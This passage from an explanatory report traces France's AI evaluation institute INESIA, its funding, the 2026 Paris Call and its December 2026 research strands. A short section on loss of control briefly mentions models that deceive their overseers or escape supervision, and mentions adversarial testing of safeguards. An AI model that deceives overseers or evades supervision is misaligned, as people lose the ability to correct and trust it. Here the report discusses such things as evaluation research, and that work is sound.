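INESIA may also have been an early example of governments narrowing their focus from AI safety in general to national security. No commentator made this argument about INESIA. It is based on the institute's name, its national security mission and the SGDSN's role, and on a comparison with changes elsewhere.

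On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. DGA Group suggested that Britain also dropped the word "safety" for diplomatic reasons, because the Trump administration associated the word with subjects it disliked, such as bias.

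DGA Group expected the American institute to follow and perhaps add a reference to innovation. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, although the centre would still test commercial models for security risks. In December 2025 the International Network also dropped "safety" and took its present name, which describes its members' technical work of measurement and evaluation.

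INESIA was named before any of these changes, two weeks before the British one, but that order does not show that France influenced the others. The British government would have had very little time to notice the new French body and rename its own institute in response, and its stated reasons have nothing to do with France. Both governments were also reacting to the same events, including Trump's return to office in January. The comparison is weaker still because the French word *sécurité* can mean either "safety" or "security".

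The other names do not follow a single trend either. Only Britain replaced "safety" with "security". The Americans chose "standards" and "innovation", and the network chose scientific terms. "Evaluation" is the only word INESIA shares with the network's new name, and it dates from the French plans of 2024.

The institute's tasks are better evidence of its purpose than its name. Chappaz said its members could assess the security of models, "notamment régalienne", meaning especially where core state functions are concerned. In the same answer she listed transparency, compliance with the AI Act and help in judging model performance. INESIA thus had a national security mission without the narrower remit that came with the British change. A security focus is also not necessarily a retreat from safety. In his commentary for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended a tighter focus on the security risks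 of the most advanced models, because the United States was more likely to accept it and it would keep attention on the dangers raised at Bletchley.

### A label on existing bodies

Wildeford's description of INESIA as a joint programme without new resources has the most direct support in the founding documents, and the institute's supporters did not dispute it. De Giovanni said its purpose was to centralise existing expertise, and Chappaz counted its lack of a separate structure as a saving. They disagreed with Wildeford only about whether this arrangement was a weakness.

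Institut Montaigne had also proposed pooling existing teams as a first step, so that choice alone does not prove that the government lacked ambition. But it wanted dedicated staff and an independent authority to follow. When D'Intorni asked about resources in March, Chappaz announced neither and named no sum, and talked instead about money saved.

Even as a label, INESIA could have some effect. Inria had dealt with the other three bodies through separate bilateral agreements, and INESIA gave all four one name to use abroad. Any improvement in their work would depend on the projects they later carried out together, so it cannot be judged from documents written in early 2025.

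## What INESIA has done since the summit

For most of its first two years, INESIA was less visible than its member bodies. On 7 December 2026, twenty-two months after its creation, it held a one-day public event on its research. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) treated the work published that day as the institute's first output. French policy had also changed by then. In November, Macron had hosted a meeting on the risks of frontier models, a subject missing from the declaration he had put to other governments in February 2025.

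### Work under the members' own names

On 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, ANSSI ran a crisis exercise on AI and cybersecurity. It used the risk analysis it had written with Inria, LNE, PEReN and other partners and presented four days earlier. In September the agency published the lessons in *AI & Cyber* (2025), describing the aim as stronger collaboration and stressing how many people from the international AI community had taken part. Such an exercise lets organisations practise what they would do when something goes wrong, but it does not measure what a model can do, which is the core work of a safety institute.

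The next substantial step came in September 2026, when Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation, according to *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from LaLIST, a French research information service. Inria's researchers are to assess the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The programme is funded under France 2030, which LNE had named as a source of support for INESIA.

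The programme is very probably the research arm of INESIA. Inria was supposed to lead the institute's research from the start. The programme's subtitle also mentions a scientific roadmap for "l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", which is INESIA's name without "national institute". But LaLIST presents the programme as part of Inria's separate role as the state's programme agency for digital research and does not mention INESIA. INESIA can only spend money through other bodies, so outsiders will find it hard to tell its budget from Inria's.

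Either way, French research in this field now has a funding figure, something INESIA's founders never gave. It is less than half of what Canada set aside for its institute. The money is also a research grant rather than an operating budget. It pays for better methods, but a government that wants an answer about a new model within a few weeks needs permanent evaluators, computing power and an agreement with the developer.

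The sum is also small by the standards of French AI policy. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reviewed the country's AI strategy in November 2025, in a report available from Vie publique, the government's information site. It put state investment in the strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, at €1.1 billion, about eighty times the cost of Inria's programme. That phase aimed to spread AI through the economy, and the auditors noted that the government had launched it without a prior evaluation. They had also found less clear progress on defence and security in the first phase. Their criticism concerns the strategy as a whole, but the government created INESIA during the second phase, when the strategy was focused on adoption.

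### Safety returns to French policy in autumn 2026

France did not join a call to keep the most advanced AI under human direction, supervision and control, which the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, issued on 21 September during the UN General Assembly. Leaders of more than 20 countries did, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that the leaders wanted safety tests before companies deploy models, independent evaluations and more openness from developers. They also proposed examining an international supervision mechanism that could set common standards and help countries share information about incidents.

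Governments set up safety institutes to work on these subjects, so it was conspicuous that France, which had one, did not sign. Le Monde Informatique cautioned that not signing is different from opposing the principle. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States and China had not signed either. Two days later the French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had still not explained the decision.

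Three weeks after that, on 14 October, Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. These councils bring the president together with senior ministers and security chiefs. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, saw this as a sign that AI now ranked with nuclear weapons and space. But she also pointed out that French companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not yet debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

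INESIA could have contributed to that meeting through the SGDSN, which steers it and is also the secretariat of the defence councils. The councils' deliberations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's evaluators did contribute. The meeting does show that INESIA's part of the French state had become important in decisions on AI.

The meeting at the Élysée on 9 November was more open. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described it as a gathering of European practitioners and researchers. It turned out larger, with about fifty people taking part in Paris or by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's president and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six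 countries as signatories (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States did not sign, despite Bessent's presence, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is much closer to Seoul than to the summit France had hosted. It describes the risks of frontier models as "inherently global". The signatories name as part of the groundwork the Seoul company commitments, the AI meeting at the G7 in Evian, which France had chaired, and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the Finnish initiative that France had not joined seven weeks earlier. Their first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods that keep up with the models.

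The signatories still want "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" and a predictable regulatory framework, the same argument the economy ministry made when it launched INESIA. They now give more attention to the most advanced models, but only six governments signed, compared with about sixty signatories to the February 2025 declaration.

The Paris Call also leaves out the hardest part of the Seoul agenda. Stanciuc reports that companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but that there are no shared risk limits, and that CeSIA thought the text was too weak. Without a common limit, a company can submit its model to testers, receive an alarming result and still decide for itself what to do. Ministers had hoped to have these thresholds ready for Paris in February 2025, but they were still missing from the November 2026 text.

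The promise of outside testing may matter most to INESIA, because the French government can cite it when asking a developer for access. But the signatories assign the common framework to "policy makers, researchers and developers" in general, and whether INESIA will get a share of it depends on later decisions.

### The research INESIA presented on 7 December 2026

Four weeks later INESIA held its day on "evaluation and security of AI" (translated). Its theme was the effect of AI on national security, and the stated purpose was to help the state adapt its response. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* sets out four strands of research:

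- cybersecurity, where researchers measure how far AI models can contribute to an attack on an information system;
- AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, which ANSSI describes in exactly the same words as the cybersecurity strand;
- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, where they measure the sensitive knowledge that models share in biology and chemistry;
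- information manipulation, where they measure the positions that models take towards narratives in public debate.

INESIA's cybersecurity work shows a change in focus since early 2025. ANSSI's pre-summit paper was mostly about attacks on AI systems, whereas INESIA's researchers now study what an AI system could do for an attacker. *Évaluer l'IA dans le domaine de la cybersécurité*, a technical report on this work published by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN, starts from the observation that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematical problems and carry out complex technical tasks. The same abilities could help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems sooner.

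Three of the four members signed that report, as they had the 2025 paper. This time, ANSSI adds that France is pursuing the work through INESIA. The SGDSN had published a more general paper, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, in February 2026, but December was the first time INESIA presented a body of research on what models can do.

The strand on weapons covers less than its heading suggests, since ANSSI mentions only biology and chemistry. It tests knowledge, meaning what a model will tell a user. This is useful because the result reflects both what the model has learned and how well its safeguards hold. But making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a knowledge test cannot show how much closer the model brings someone to making one. It is a first step towards addressing the Seoul ministers' worry about such weapons, and is cheaper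 than an experiment with people in a laboratory.

Only the strand on information manipulation has a clear counterpart in the Paris declaration. It also partly answers Christelle D'Intorni's doubts about INESIA and information warfare. ANSSI expects the results to help the state detect and describe foreign manipulation, especially when it involves AI. This is the most politically delicate of the four strands because a body steered from the Prime Minister's office is examining how models treat contested claims, and Vance had come to Paris to warn against censorship. Much will depend on which narratives the researchers choose and whether they publish the list.

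### Loss of control, and the other gaps

ANSSI does not mention loss of human control in its description of any strand. It would fit most naturally in the agent strand, because an agent that acts by itself for hours has more opportunity to escape supervision than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. The agent strand is hard to judge because its description repeats the wording of the cybersecurity one. ANSSI may have pasted the same text twice by mistake, or INESIA may be running the same kind of test on agents. ANSSI also says that the work feeds into advice on deploying agents, which suggests that the researchers see agents as something organisations must secure as well as a possible tool for attackers.

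Even on the generous reading, these are tests of capability, showing whether a model can help break into a system when asked. Loss of control also depends on what a model tends to do without being asked, such as whether it deceives the people overseeing it. Researchers test for such tendencies by giving the model an opportunity to misbehave and watching whether it does. The cyber results would still be relevant, since a model that cannot break into anything is easier to contain. INESIA's general remit includes studying the behaviour of advanced AI, which leaves room for research on such tendencies, but this was not one of the four subjects the institute chose to present.

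INESIA's other two missions also received little attention. Support for regulation came up as a benefit of the security work, which ANSSI says helps to implement the AI Act at European level. Tests of ordinary performance and reliability, such as the ranking of language models that Inria was preparing in 2025, had no strand. LNE, the member with the longest record in that kind of measurement, did not co-publish the technical report. The theme of the day explains some of this, and Inria's new programme does cover reliability, but the first substantial body of research INESIA had to show was nearly all about national security.

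### Plans for 2027

INESIA has five aims for 2027. It wants to strengthen its evaluation methods, follow the diagnosis of AI incidents, work more closely with other French evaluators, cooperate more with the institutes in the International Network, and develop "sovereign" (translated) skills in adversarial methods. In adversarial testing, evaluators try to get round a model's safeguards as an attacker would. An institute that relies on tests by the developer or a foreign government has to trust their account of how well the safeguards hold.

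Several of these aims fit the Paris Call, whose signatories asked for rigorous evaluation standards and quick progress on incident reporting. They also fit CIANum's call for an evaluation ecosystem around INESIA. That ecosystem still seems to be at an early stage, since closer ties with French evaluators remain an aim for 2027. ANSSI gives no staff numbers, budget or deadlines for these plans, so it will be as hard to hold INESIA to them as it was to its founding missions.

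Boursorama's coverage of the event said that France is far behind the United States and China in building AI models, and is trying to gain influence in AI safety instead by pointing to INESIA's expertise.
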